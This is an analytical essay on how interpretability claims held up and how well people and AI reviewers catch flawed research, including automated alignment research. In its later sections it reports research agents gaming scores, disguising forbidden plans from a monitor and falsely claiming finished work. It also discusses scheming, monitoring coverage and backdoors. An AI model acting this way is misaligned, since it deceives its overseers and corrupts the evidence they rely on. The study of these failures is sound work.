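Supervised probes did better than sparse autoencoders in most of the practical tests described earlier, and they are also in commercial use. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and reports that its findings informed the probes now running in Google's public Gemini models. Probes add little compute because the model already computes the activations they read. Having a second, equally capable model read every prompt could double the compute.

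The ordinary linear probe missed 99% of attacks hidden in very long prompts and 70% of short attacks that used known jailbreaks. It misses attacks in long prompts because it averages the scores of all the words. Suppose harmful words score 4 and harmless ones −1. A prompt with 20 harmful and 30 harmless words averages (80 − 30)/50 = 1, so a probe with a threshold of zero flags it. If someone hides the same request in 900,000 words of harmless code, the average is almost exactly −1, so the probe misses it.

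Using the highest score instead of the average catches more long attacks but also raises more false alarms. A linear probe that kept its highest moving average missed only 2% of the long attacks, but it raised false alarms on 14% of harmless long prompts and 75% of harmless conversations about security. The team's preferred probe passes each activation through a small neural network, takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest. It missed 3% of the long attacks and raised false alarms on 1.2% of harmless long prompts.

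| Detector | Weighted error |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 2.21% |
| Preferred probe | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | 3.71% |
| Linear probe | 6.18% |

This error measure counts a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times as heavily as a missed attack. Kramár and colleagues write that a variant of their preferred probe outperforms all the language models, but in their results that variant has an error of 2.50%, slightly higher than Flash's and Pro's. The best result came from a combination in which the probe decided the clear cases and passed the uncertain 8% to Flash. The error bars are wide, so small differences mean little.

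Kramár and colleagues drew their training and test data from different sources, which protects against some of the chance wins that misled the team testing autoencoder probes. They acknowledge that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote the attacks as stories, their preferred probe missed 42% of them.

Supervised probing has held up as a way to detect things people can label, on data similar to the training data. The simplest version fails on real traffic.

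### A network that adds on a circle

Modular addition works like a clock: with a modulus of 113, adding 100 and 20 gives 7. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on this task and worked out its method. The network places each number on a circle, using the angle wa for the number a, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. It then combines the two numbers:

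cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

It does the same for the sine and uses both results to score each possible answer c by summing cos(w(a + b − c)) over a few frequencies w.

This score is highest at the right answer because a cosine reaches 1 only when its angle is a multiple of 2π. For the right c, a + b − c is either 0 or 113, so the angle is 0 or 2πk and every term equals 1. For a wrong c, k(a + b − c) is never a multiple of 113, because 113 is prime, so every term is below 1.

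One frequency would be enough in principle, but some wrong answer would always score cos(2π/113), or 0.998, against 1 for the right answer. Several frequencies help because they give high scores to different wrong answers. With a modulus of 7 and only k = 1, the right answer scores 1 and the best wrong one 0.62. Adding k = 2 raises the right answer to 2 and lowers the best wrong one to 0.40. Nanda and colleagues checked their account by ablation and found that the network needed its few key frequencies but performed well without the others.

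In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong and colleagues found that similar networks can learn another method. These networks average the two points on the circle instead of multiplying:

(cos(wa) + cos(wb))/2 = cos(w(a − b)/2) cos(w(a + b)/2)

The sine works the same way, so the midpoint lies on a line through the centre whose direction depends only on a + b, which is enough to find the answer. But the midpoint's distance from the centre depends on a − b, so a frequency is almost useless when a and b lie on opposite sides of the circle. The score becomes |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c)).

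Both scores peak at the same c, so the answers alone don't show which method a network uses. The extra factor distinguishes the two methods because it makes a network's confidence depend on a − b. Zhong and colleagues found that small changes to the architecture or training could switch a network between methods, and that some networks used both at once.

Nanda and colleagues' account of their own network still stands, but the more general idea that a network trained on modular addition will learn this algorithm holds less widely than it first seemed to.

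### The board inside Othello-GPT

In Othello, players take turns placing black and white discs and flip their opponent's discs. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves, without showing it the board or telling it the rules. They then trained probes, which were small neural networks, to read the state of the board from the model's activations. The probes got 1.7% of squares wrong, compared with about 26% for probes trained on a network with random weights. When the researchers edited the activations to flip a disc, the model's predictions shifted to moves that were legal on the altered board.

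Linear probes had an error of around 20%, so Li and colleagues concluded that the representation was nonlinear. In 2023 Nanda showed that linear probes work well when trained to detect "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white".

Whether a linear probe works can depend on how the discs are labelled. Let s be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 otherwise, and let t be 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The disc is black when (s, t) is (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and white when it is (1, −1) or (−1, 1). The two black cases add up to zero in any weighted sum of s and t, as do the two white cases, so no threshold can put both black cases on one side and both white cases on the other. A linear probe for colour therefore fails here even though the network represents ownership linearly.

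The claim that the network tracks the board has held up, and only the claim about how it represents the board failed. A 2024 analysis on the LessWrong forum suggested that the network works out the board with many local rules of thumb, so "world model" may be too tidy a description.

### Steering vectors

Researchers usually find a steering vector by difference of means, then add it to a model's activations to make a behaviour more or less likely. Early demonstrations in 2023 were impressive because a single vector could make a model more agreeable or change the subject of its text.

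*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), by Daniel Tan and colleagues, measured the effect on each input separately. The effect varied widely, and for some concepts the vector pushed many answers the wrong way. An average hides this variation. If a vector raises a model's preference for an answer by one point on 70 questions and lowers it by one point on 30, the average effect is still +0.4. Part of the effect also came from irrelevant biases, such as a preference for the answer labeled "A". Vectors often still worked when the prompt changed, but for several concepts they didn't.

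Adding a direction to a model's activations can change its behaviour, but less broadly than the demonstrations suggested. This matters for safety testing because Anthropic used such a vector to suppress Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being in a test. An average shift in behaviour in those tests doesn't show what happened in any single scenario.

### The global workspace claim

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. According to global workspace theory in neuroscience, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. Gurnee and colleagues report that language models have a small set of representations that play a similar role and that the models can describe, hold in mind and reason with. The paper takes no position on whether models have experiences.

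They found these representations with the *Jacobian lens*. For each word in the model's vocabulary, the lens finds a direction in the activations along which a small push makes the model more likely to write that word, now or later. They averaged this effect over a thousand prompts to separate the words a model is generally ready to write from those it happens to write in one context. The older *logit lens* applies the model's final readout step directly to earlier layers.

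The most interesting experiments swap one concept for another. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" while Claude read a Spanish passage, Claude named French as the language and gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello, but it continued the passage in Spanish. When they suppressed the representations, the model still spoke fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. Anthropic puts this more strongly in its summary for general readers, saying that Claude "lost its higher-order cognitive functions".

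Outside experts have already responded, some at Anthropic's invitation. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) includes comments from two neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory. They call the finding a landmark, but they wanted evidence of *ignition*, the sudden all-or-nothing entry of information into the workspace. Anthropic added analyses that partly address this request. The neuroscientists also proposed showing a model an image at increasing contrast to check whether the workspace switches on abruptly while earlier layers respond gradually.

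Nanda's contribution to the same collection includes a test on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. He says that he replicated the core claims, but the results were mixed:

- The experiments on several languages and on typing errors replicated.
- Asking the model to report on its representations gave a weak positive effect, and asking it to hold a concept in mind had moderate success.
- In questions that need an intermediate step, such as the capital of the country that makes champagne, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate country. The method may therefore have worked only because the directions for France and Paris are similar.
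- The experiments on poetry and arithmetic failed.

Nanda had found the poetry and arithmetic results among the most convincing in Anthropic's paper. He thinks his own errors or a weaker model could explain the failures, which is plausible. Still, some of the best evidence for multi-step reasoning comes from Claude, whose activations outsiders can't inspect. He had also suspected, before reading the paper, that such a working memory existed.

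A self-described beginner reported a clearer failure in *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*. On GPT-2 small, the Jacobian lens was worse than the logit lens at recovering the model's next word in all 11 layers tested. It was also worse at predicting words further ahead, which should be its strength. The code passed two sensible checks. However, the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2, and a model that small may have no workspace. The result is weak evidence against the claim about Claude and better evidence that the Jacobian lens isn't superior on every model.

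### What the surviving claims had in common

The table compares several results. "Known answer" means that researchers could check the finding against something they already knew or could work out completely.

| Result | Broadest claim | Known answer? | Comparison in early work | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | Cause most in-context learning | In tiny models | Other heads | Copying held, broad claim narrowed |
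| Modular addition | One network's algorithm | Yes | Other frequencies | Held, but other networks differ |
| Othello-GPT | Network tracks the board | Yes | Random weights | Held, but the form was wrong |
| Steering vectors | A direction controls a behaviour | No | Prompts and fine-tuning | Narrowed |
| Contrast-consistent search | Finds what a model knows | Only on clear questions | Principal component analysis | Overturned |
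| Sparse autoencoders | List all of a model's features | No | Random network, one layer | Complete list failed |
| Unlearning | Removes hazardous knowledge | No | Three older methods | Overturned |

Whether the first paper included a comparison doesn't distinguish the results that held up from those that shrank. Burns and colleagues took it as good news that their method nearly tied with principal component analysis, and Bricken and colleagues ran their comparison only on a one-layer model. A comparison helps only if it is the right one and researchers act on the result when it is unwelcome.

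The breadth of a claim seems to matter more. The best evidence comes from papers that made both a narrow and a broad claim, because the researchers, models and data were the same for both. Olsson and colleagues' copying mechanism held up, but their hypothesis about in-context learning had to be narrowed. Contrast pairs still separate true answers from false ones on clean questions, but the method doesn't identify what a model knows. Part of this pattern is true by definition, since a narrower claim has fewer ways to be wrong. Narrow claims can still fail, though. The indirect-object circuit concerned one task in one small model, and it failed the strictest tests.

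Exact predictions helped results hold up when rival explanations predicted something else. Flipping a disc in Othello-GPT's board representation changed its moves to ones that were legal on the new board, which would be hard to explain if the model didn't use that representation. Contrast-consistent search also had an exact criterion, but many features unrelated to truth satisfy it equally well.

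The modular-addition network was small enough for researchers to check almost completely. But in Yin and Steinhardt's smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally for few-shot learning, so researchers studying small models could easily overestimate the importance of induction heads.

In these few cases, narrow claims and known answers usually came together, so we can't separate their effects. Gemini's probes are a partial exception. They work on a very large model whose internals nobody fully understands, but researchers can check them against labeled requests. This one case suggests that having a known answer matters more than having a small network.

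None of the surviving results is close to meeting the field's larger ambitions. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei writes that Anthropic aims to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. The workspace claim is also broad, and nobody has known correct answers about a model's thoughts to check it against. If it follows the pattern of the earlier cases, the finding that swapping certain concepts changes a model's answers will probably hold up, while the comparison with the brain will probably be scaled back. Anthropic has released code for the lens, so outsiders can soon test this on open models.

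## How well people and AI reviewers catch flawed research

Most of the corrections in the earlier sections came from people who reran a method, while journal reviewers usually only read the paper. To find out how much reviewers notice, medical researchers have planted errors in manuscripts and counted how many each reviewer reported.

### Planted errors in medical manuscripts

*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026), a paper about letting groups of AI agents do research, summarises three of these trials. In 1998, Fiona Godlee and others planted eight weaknesses in a manuscript and sent it to reviewers at a general medical journal. The 221 reviewers who sent back a report found two on average, and 16% found none. Hiding the names of the manuscript's authors or making reviewers sign their reports didn't change how many weaknesses they found.

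Also in 1998, William Baxt and others tested reviewers with an invented manuscript containing ten major errors. The 203 reviewers found about a third of the errors, and 68% didn't notice that the results failed to support the conclusions. Of the planted errors, that one is most like the alignment cases, where the numbers were often right but didn't support the claim.

The largest trial, reported in *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004), randomly assigned reviewers to a workshop, a self-study package or no training. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) then analysed which errors they found. On the first manuscript, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 out of nine major errors. The average rose only to 2.7 and 3.0 on two later manuscripts, and short training made little difference. Cochrane, an organisation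 that reviews medical evidence, looked at ten studies of reviewer training and also concluded that training may improve error detection slightly.

A reviewer who has found two fatal flaws may not list the rest, so these counts could understate what reviewers noticed. But this can't explain the whole result, because the reviewers who didn't recommend rejection found fewer errors than those who did. The error reviewers caught most often was a biased way of assigning patients to treatments. More than 60% of those who recommended rejection reported it, compared with less than 40% of the others.

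Several reviewers catch more errors than one, but they still miss many. If each has a 30% chance of spotting an error, three reviewers working separately will all miss it 34% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). The real figure is probably higher, because an error that one reviewer misses tends to be hard for the others to spot too. Reviewers often disagree about the same manuscript. Across 48 studies, their average agreement was 0.17 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

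These trials are old and concern medicine, so the exact rates may not carry over to machine learning. Alignment researchers can often download a model and test a paper's claims on it, whereas medical reviewers can't test claims on patients. The trials are therefore better evidence about reviewers who only read a paper than about those who also test its claims.

### Two versions of the same experiment

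Language models can read far more papers than people can, and researchers now test them with planted errors too. For *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) had a language model write up experiments from prominent papers at three machine-learning conferences as proposals of about 1,050 words, then make a copy of each with one planted flaw. The change typically affects 2% of the text.

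The tampered experiments have familiar flaws. In a fifth of the pairs, the tampered experiment also changes something besides the factor under study, so nobody could tell which change caused the result. Others give one method more tuning than its rival or use a metric that doesn't match the claim.

Ebadian and colleagues show a model both versions and ask which is sounder. They ask twice, reversing the order the second time, and count a pair as solved only if the model picks the original both times. Guessing would solve 25% of the 1,858 pairs. Claude Opus 5 solved 77.9%. Claude Fable 5 solved 79.6% of the pairs it answered, or 73.5% if the pairs it declined to answer count as failures. The older Claude Opus 4.6 solved 43%. All of these scores would be higher on an unfiltered set, because the researchers removed pairs that some models found easy.

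The order in which a model saw the two versions mattered a great deal. Opus 4.6 picked the original in about 66% of single comparisons, but picked it in both orders far less often. When a model was right in only one order, the original had usually come first. Luck doesn't explain most of these cases, because another model compared the explanations with the planted flaws and found that the stronger models had identified the flaw in more than 86% of them. So a model could name the flaw in one order and excuse it in the other. In one pair, the tampered version left failed runs out of the win rate, and one model called this a red flag in one order and a perfect solution in the other.

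Models also mistook detail and openness for rigour. One preferred a tampered design that leaked a little information into training, because the design disclosed the leak. Others defended a flaw as standard practice. Models did better when the researchers told them that one design was flawed, and better still when told the type of flaw.

Real reviewers don't have a clean copy to compare against, so the researchers had models rate each proposal by itself from 0 to 100, and counted a pair as correct if the original got the higher rating. Guessing would get 50%. Opus 5 did best, at 68.8%, and every model did worse than when it compared the two versions directly. The results from rating proposals separately are more relevant to anyone who wants to use a model to screen them.

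### When people disagree about what counts as a flaw

Ebadian and colleagues also asked people with graduate training in machine learning to check 210 pairs. Each person saw the two versions with the differences highlighted and chose the sounder one. They then saw the intended flaw and judged whether it was real and serious. They accepted 166 as valid and rejected 44 because the flaw was debatable or absent.

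That is a rejection rate of 21%, but the sample contained an unusually large share of pairs that the best models had failed. After correcting for this, the researchers estimate that 86% of the whole benchmark is valid. Only one person checked each pair, so a second reviewer might have disagreed with some of the verdicts.

The reviewers saw each planted flaw written out next to a version of the proposal without it. In most of the rejected pairs, they agreed that the change altered the experiment, but not that it made the experiment clearly worse. Some saw a legitimate alternative or a trade-off, and others said that it depended on assumptions the proposal didn't state.

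Whether a research design is sound depends on the claim it has to support, and a proposal may leave that claim vague. For example, DeepMind's test of autoencoder probes on harmful requests supported a claim about usefulness better than one about the model's own concepts. Ebadian and colleagues add that reviewers can't settle some design questions by reading, because someone would have to run both versions and compare the results.

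Human reviewers rejected 27 of the 79 pairs that all three of the strongest models in one comparison had failed. Some of the models' "errors" are therefore probably errors in the benchmark, or questions on which competent people disagree. The validation can't show how well people find such flaws unaided, because the reviewers knew that one version in every pair was a tampered copy.

### A hundred errors in psychology papers

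Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, set a task closer to ordinary reviewing. He planted ten errors in each of ten published psychology papers and gave the papers to language models and two commercial reviewing tools. The models found nearly all of his first set of errors, so he made a harder set, partly by deleting important information.

The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 of the errors, and the worst, a commercial tool, caught 30. Running the same model three times added nothing, but different models caught different errors, and all the systems together caught 93.

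All seven errors that no system caught were omissions. For one of them, Litvak had removed a paper's statement that the researchers had reported every measure and exclusion, along with its information about pre-registration (filing a public plan before the study). Without these, readers can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and reported only the one that worked.

Many of the errors in alignment research were also omissions, such as the unexplained histogram in the CCS paper or the missing baseline in early work on autoencoder probes. Because nothing on the page is wrong, a reviewer has to know what should be there to notice an omission.

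GPT-5.5 caught 71 of the planted errors, but it wrote 512 comments on the ten papers, about 51 for each. Litvak didn't check whether the other comments were right. Some may be, since the original papers had faults of their own, but he notes that these models are known to raise false objections. If most of the comments are wrong, a reader has to go through dozens per paper to find the few that matter, and pooling several systems adds more. Litvak also had Claude help create the planted errors, and he checked only some of them by hand.

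The figures of 71% for the best model and 25–33% for people are not comparable, because the papers and errors differ and the models could make any number of comments. Litvak's result does agree with a University of Chicago study he cites, in which the best system found 71.6% of the errors planted in papers from eight subject areas.

Pooling several models' lists of errors works because only one model needs to notice each error. A majority vote on whether a paper is sound can still be unreliable, because the models may share blind spots. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a study in which nine model judges made the same mistakes so often that the panel was equivalent to about two independent votes.

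### Agents that fix known alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested AI agents as researchers rather than reviewers. The work came from Anthropic and its fellows programme. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 tackled ten known failures, such as sycophancy, deception and giving in to jailbreaks. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed ways to train a small open model, tested them and saw the scores.

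A method's score is the share of the gap it closes between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. If the model starts at 0.4 on a benchmark and reaches 0.7, the method has closed half of the gap. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the overall score was the geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. A method that closes 80% of the gap on one benchmark and 20% on another would score 40% across those two. Chen and colleagues disqualified any method that made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

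The share of the gap that the best methods closed ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for *reward hacking*, which means exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to larger models, and mostly to an automated audit that tests a model over several turns of conversation.

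Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety wrote 30 ideas for seven of the failures, and each researcher had up to eight hours. The best agent method searched for an average of 6.4 hours and beat the best human idea on all seven.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The people submitted one idea and never saw how it scored, while the agents tried about 150 methods and improved them after each result. Some of the human ideas might have scored much better after a second attempt. On three of the seven failures, no human idea that passed the ability checks scored above zero.

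The agents' result is also the highest of many noisy scores. If 150 methods were equally good and each score was off by about 3 points in a random direction, the highest score would be about 8 points too high. Chen and colleagues also say that their participants may not represent the strongest researchers, who could have more time and resources.

They also started 30 runs from a human idea and 30 without one. The two groups did about equally well, so the agents didn't seem to need a person to choose the direction on these problems. But people had already chosen the failures and the benchmarks, and a lot of false progress in this field began with those choices.

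In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. The resulting model closed 65% of the gap on the automated audit, compared with 72% for the released model. The agent had been improving its score on that same audit, which makes the result less impressive.

### Cheating that an AI monitor noticed

Earlier papers had found that research agents tend to cheat, so Chen and colleagues had a model check each method's code before training. Afterwards, a second check searched the full record of each run, including the agent's written reasoning. Opus 4.8 reviewed anything suspicious and confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases (2.4%).

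In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. One agent wrote that "it's just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Ten involved training data that copied a benchmark's format, and in eight the agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewing model. Some cases fell into more than one group. None of these methods became a reported result, though one lucky rerun made the top three for its failure.

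The 2.4% includes only what the monitor caught, and the agents often made detection easy by writing down what they were doing. Chen and colleagues say that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent might tamper with the scoring or pick out favourable runs. Human researchers can also benefit from a lucky score, as the first results on autoencoder probes showed.

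### Agents that write whole papers

That study used benchmarks to decide whether a method worked, so it provides little evidence of how well people judge AI-made research. In other studies, people judged the research themselves. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe one from July 2026 by Peter Kirgis and others. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 started from the same point as two human teams who were preparing conference papers on open problems in AI. It had six days, a computing budget and no scientific help.

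The agent completed a lot of engineering, but neither of its papers made real progress on the question. The researchers behind the original projects judged both papers and rejected them. They had worked on the same questions, which gave them an advantage that most reviewers don't have. A second attempt at one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways. Two papers are a small sample, and newer models may do better.

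ScientistTwo, a Google system that also uses Opus 4.8, got much better reviews. Nine people scored 33 of its papers and rated them about as good as accepted human papers. The problems it worked on came from published papers and included a dataset and a program to score the result, while the problems in Kirgis's study were open-ended. The system's developers also ran most of the evaluation. Of the two AI reviewers they used, the one that was part of the system accepted 92% of its papers, and the one kept out of development accepted 72%. The second may be stricter, or the system may have learned to write papers that the first tends to accept.

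Gusev and Bernal Neira cite further evidence that neither AI reviewers nor the agents' own reports are enough to catch flawed research. In a study of 37 AI-written manuscripts, ten passed an automated review. Human reviewers later found invented or unsupported claims in accepted manuscripts. In another study, agents reported that their work was complete in 641 of 849 failed runs.

They also ran their own experiment, in which groups of agents worked on optimisation and physical science. Within weeks, the agents produced 22 paper drafts and many more notes. The two researchers estimate that reviewing all of this would take them months. They found no major scientific errors in the parts they had checked, but they acknowledge that some may remain, and the medical trials suggest that careful readers can miss a lot.

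### Alignment experts and AI-made alignment research

None of these studies tests whether alignment experts can spot a subtle flaw in alignment research produced by AI. Kirgis's judges were experts, but the papers they rejected had failed in obvious ways. A paper with a convincing result and the wrong baseline would be much harder to reject. The auditing game with a hidden objective was closer to this level of difficulty, but its investigators knew there was something to find.

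Experts might do better than the medical reviewers because they can ask for the code and run a control, but they might do worse because AI can produce more papers than anyone has time to test, and it may make errors that people aren't used to looking for.

A direct test would give alignment researchers a mix of sound and flawed AI-written papers, without saying how many were flawed. The researchers would have the code and a fixed amount of time, and the organisers would count both missed flaws and false alarms. Choosing the flawed papers would be the hardest part. The 44 rejected pairs in *Tampered ML* show that a written description of a flaw may not convince people that it matters, so the organisers would need to confirm each flaw by running the experiment with and without it.

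## What the human record implies for research produced by AI

Nobody seems to have run a test like that, so the best evidence on whether people would recognise false progress in AI-made alignment research is how they handled their own. The natural inference is pessimistic, and it has four steps:

1. Researchers accepted wrong results from colleagues who weren't trying to mislead them.
2. AI agents will also produce wrong results that look convincing.
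3. People will catch these no better than they caught their colleagues' errors.
4. Some of the errors will do serious harm before anyone catches them.

The earlier cases show that honest researchers can mislead much of a field, but not how often this happens. None of the critics alleged fraud, and some had hoped to use the methods they tested. But a few people, such as Casper, had doubts early on.

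AI agents clearly produce wrong work too. Bowkis and colleagues, of the UK's AI Security Institute, report that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time on impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Impossible tasks are an extreme case, and people can catch many of these errors fairly easily, but it is unclear whether they will catch subtler ones in time.

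### Work that nobody can reliably mark

Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated alignment research could go badly wrong even if the agents aren't *scheming*, which means covertly pursuing a hidden goal. They consider a plan in which each generation of agents helps people to assess the next. At every stage, the team produces an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate of the probability that the next agent isn't scheming. If the estimate is high enough, the developer deploys that agent. One over-optimistic assessment could therefore put a misaligned agent on the team that checks all later agents.

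Some research tasks have clear criteria, so experts agree on whether a proof is valid or a piece of code runs. People also judge some fuzzy tasks well. For example, people can reliably tell whether a photo contains a bus, even though it is hard to write down a rule for this. Bowkis and colleagues worry about *hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks*, which have no clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Their two main examples are deciding what a proxy reveals about the property that matters, and combining pieces of evidence whose errors are linked. In a footnote, they add a third, deciding which lines of research deserve resources.

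The human record is good evidence that people misjudge proxies. Researchers wrongly took a probe's accuracy as a sign that the probe had found a model's knowledge, an autoencoder's good reconstruction as a sign that it had found the model's features, and a model's low test score as a sign that its knowledge was gone.

The cases do not easily illustrate how to combine evidence, so this example is invented. Ten papers each support the claim that an agent is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. But suppose that all ten rely on the same theory of how agents behave, and that this theory has a 10% chance of being false. If it is false, all ten papers are wrong, so the chance of that is at least 10%, about a million times higher, and a reader could not discover this from any single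 paper.

The human cases contain a smaller version of the problem. When Li and colleagues tested their unlearning method, the model scored low on hazardous questions and probes failed to find the answers. Disrupted activations could have caused both results, so they were not the independent pieces of evidence they appeared to be.

### Why AI errors may be harder to spot

Human research contains errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect errors in research produced by AI to be harder to find. The human cases can illustrate only two of these reasons, selection for approval and correlated errors.

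An agent trained on people's ratings of its research learns to produce work that looks right to them, which is the same as being right only where they judge well. Elsewhere, the errors that remain are mostly ones the raters don't notice. Human researchers also select for approval, but more weakly. Visual appeal guided the design of many saliency maps, and Anthropic chose the Golden Gate Bridge latent because it was vivid. But a person picks from a handful of results, whereas training can adjust an agent to suit its raters' judgement many thousands of times. The human cases therefore show how selection for approval works, but probably understate how strong it can be in trained agents.

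Copies of one agent share the same weights and training, so their errors are correlated. Human researchers also share sources of error. Google's public autoencoders all started from the same random seed, which made latents in different layers seem to match, and researchers scored one unlearning method after another on the same benchmarks. But the human field had some protection because most corrections came from other groups, some of them rivals. A thousand copies of one agent would lack that protection. Bowkis and colleagues add that agents will at some point design their own metrics, and a flaw in a metric spreads to all the work that later optimises for it. The WMDP scores show that people can keep using a flawed metric long after someone has exposed it.

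The human record contains only the kinds of mistakes that people make. Critics often knew what to look for because the errors were familiar, such as a weak baseline or a lucky choice of results. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that saves a test for scheming as `scheming_test.py`, which reveals to the model that it is being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this. Models can also recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so information could leak through channels that no reviewer would think to check. The cheating that Chen and colleagues found in their agents' logs was ordinary by comparison. That is only mildly reassuring, because monitors mostly detect the kinds of cheating they were designed to detect.

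The cases also involve too little research to show what happens when there is much more to check. Each correction took a few people weeks or months, which is feasible for a dozen prominent claims. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from Apollo Research, collects figures on how much agent activity people still look at. Each week, Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of its agents' work, or one or two in every thousand. People review about 50 of the flagged transcripts, which is about 0.0001% of all the activity or less. According to the report, reviewers facing this volume have to choose between approving work without properly checking it and handing the review to other agents. The monitors mainly look for harmful behaviour, so these figures don't measure what share of research findings gets a careful reading, but they do show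 how little time people have for each piece of work.

An alignment method for very capable AI might rest on arguments that people can't follow at all. The human record has no comparable case. The proof against contrast-consistent search, for example, takes a few lines of school algebra.

### Whether judging is easier than producing

Jan Leike, then working on alignment at OpenAI, made the best-known hopeful argument in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). He thinks people only need to build an AI system that does useful alignment research and then judge its work, rather than solve the whole alignment problem themselves, because "evaluation is easier than generation". A football fan can see who is winning without being able to play, and a customer can compare smartphones without being able to build one.

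Leike's most relevant example is academic research. He estimates that writing a paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, takes more than 1,000 hours. Four reviews take about 12 hours in total. When the organisers had two committees review the same papers, the committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. Leike considers this an incredibly high rate for so little effort.

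Agreement of 77% is only about two fifths of the way from chance to perfect agreement, because two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree 62.5% of the time (0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75). Two committees can also agree and both be wrong, if they both find a flawed paper convincing. The paper on contrast-consistent search passed a conference's review.

Leike claims only that his examples strongly suggest that alignment research is easier to judge than to do. He also argues that if judging it were as hard as doing it, purely human research would be in trouble too, because a person who solved alignment couldn't convince anyone else. This is a good reply to people who would rather leave the work to humans, but it doesn't make the research any easier to judge.

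The corrections partly support his principle. Many of the decisive checks took little work, such as running a method on a network with random weights, deleting gendered words from a training set or adding a rare word to a prompt. But someone had to think of each check first. Burns and colleagues published the comparison that undermined their own loss function without seeing what it meant.

Leike acknowledges that judging work can be harder than producing it. Forging a signature can be easier than detecting the forgery, and work designed to mislead may be much harder to judge than honest work. For instance, a system that controls only the random numbers used in training can plant a hidden backdoor in a model, and a reviewer who doesn't know this is possible won't look for it. If code is too dangerous to run, rewriting it may be easier than finding a fault by reading it.

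The post also shows how other plans can rely on false progress. Leike mentions a recent paper suggesting that researchers might read a model's beliefs directly, and hopes this will help if the result replicates. The description fits contrast-consistent search. Roger largely reproduced that method's accuracy, but the claim about beliefs still failed, so replication was the wrong test. Leike was still optimistic in January 2026, when he subtitled *Alignment is not solved* "But it increasingly looks solvable", although he noted that several early models trained heavily with reinforcement learning had cheated on tests or lied.

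*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, which reports on the agents that tackled ten known failures, gives a different answer to Bowkis and colleagues. The study used benchmarks fixed in advance to judge whether a method worked, so flawed human judgement of the agents' output couldn't hide a failure. This is an advantage for failures that people can already measure, although people still have to choose the right benchmarks.

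### What repeated attempts do to a good reviewer

The main objection to Leike's principle predates his 2022 post. One commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment*, which links to an earlier version of his plan, argued that rewarding research for looking promising to a reviewer also rewards research that fools the reviewer. On this view, judging research stops being easier than producing it once the producer is optimising for the reviewer's approval.

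As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose agents produce 100 pieces of research, 30 of which have a serious flaw. If reviewers accept all 70 sound pieces and catch 70% of the flawed ones, they reject 21 and let 9 through. That leaves 9 flawed pieces among the 79 accepted, or 11%.

Now suppose an agent can submit each flawed piece up to five times, and the reviewers have an independent 70% chance of catching the flaw each time. The chance that they catch it all five times is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so the other 83% of the flawed pieces, about 25 of the 30, eventually get through. The reviewers accept 95 pieces in total, and 25 of them (26%) are flawed. They are as careful as before, but their approval is much weaker evidence that a piece is sound. With unlimited attempts, all 30 flawed pieces would get through.

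The result depends on each attempt being independent. If reviewers remember the flaw, they will reject the piece every time, and the share stays at 11%. Resubmission is useful if the agent fixes the flaw after a rejection. But an agent that learns from rejections what reviewers notice could get flawed work through faster than in the example. The 70% detection rate is also generous, given that medical reviewers found only about a third of the errors that researchers had planted. At that rate, 22% of the accepted work would be flawed after a single round.

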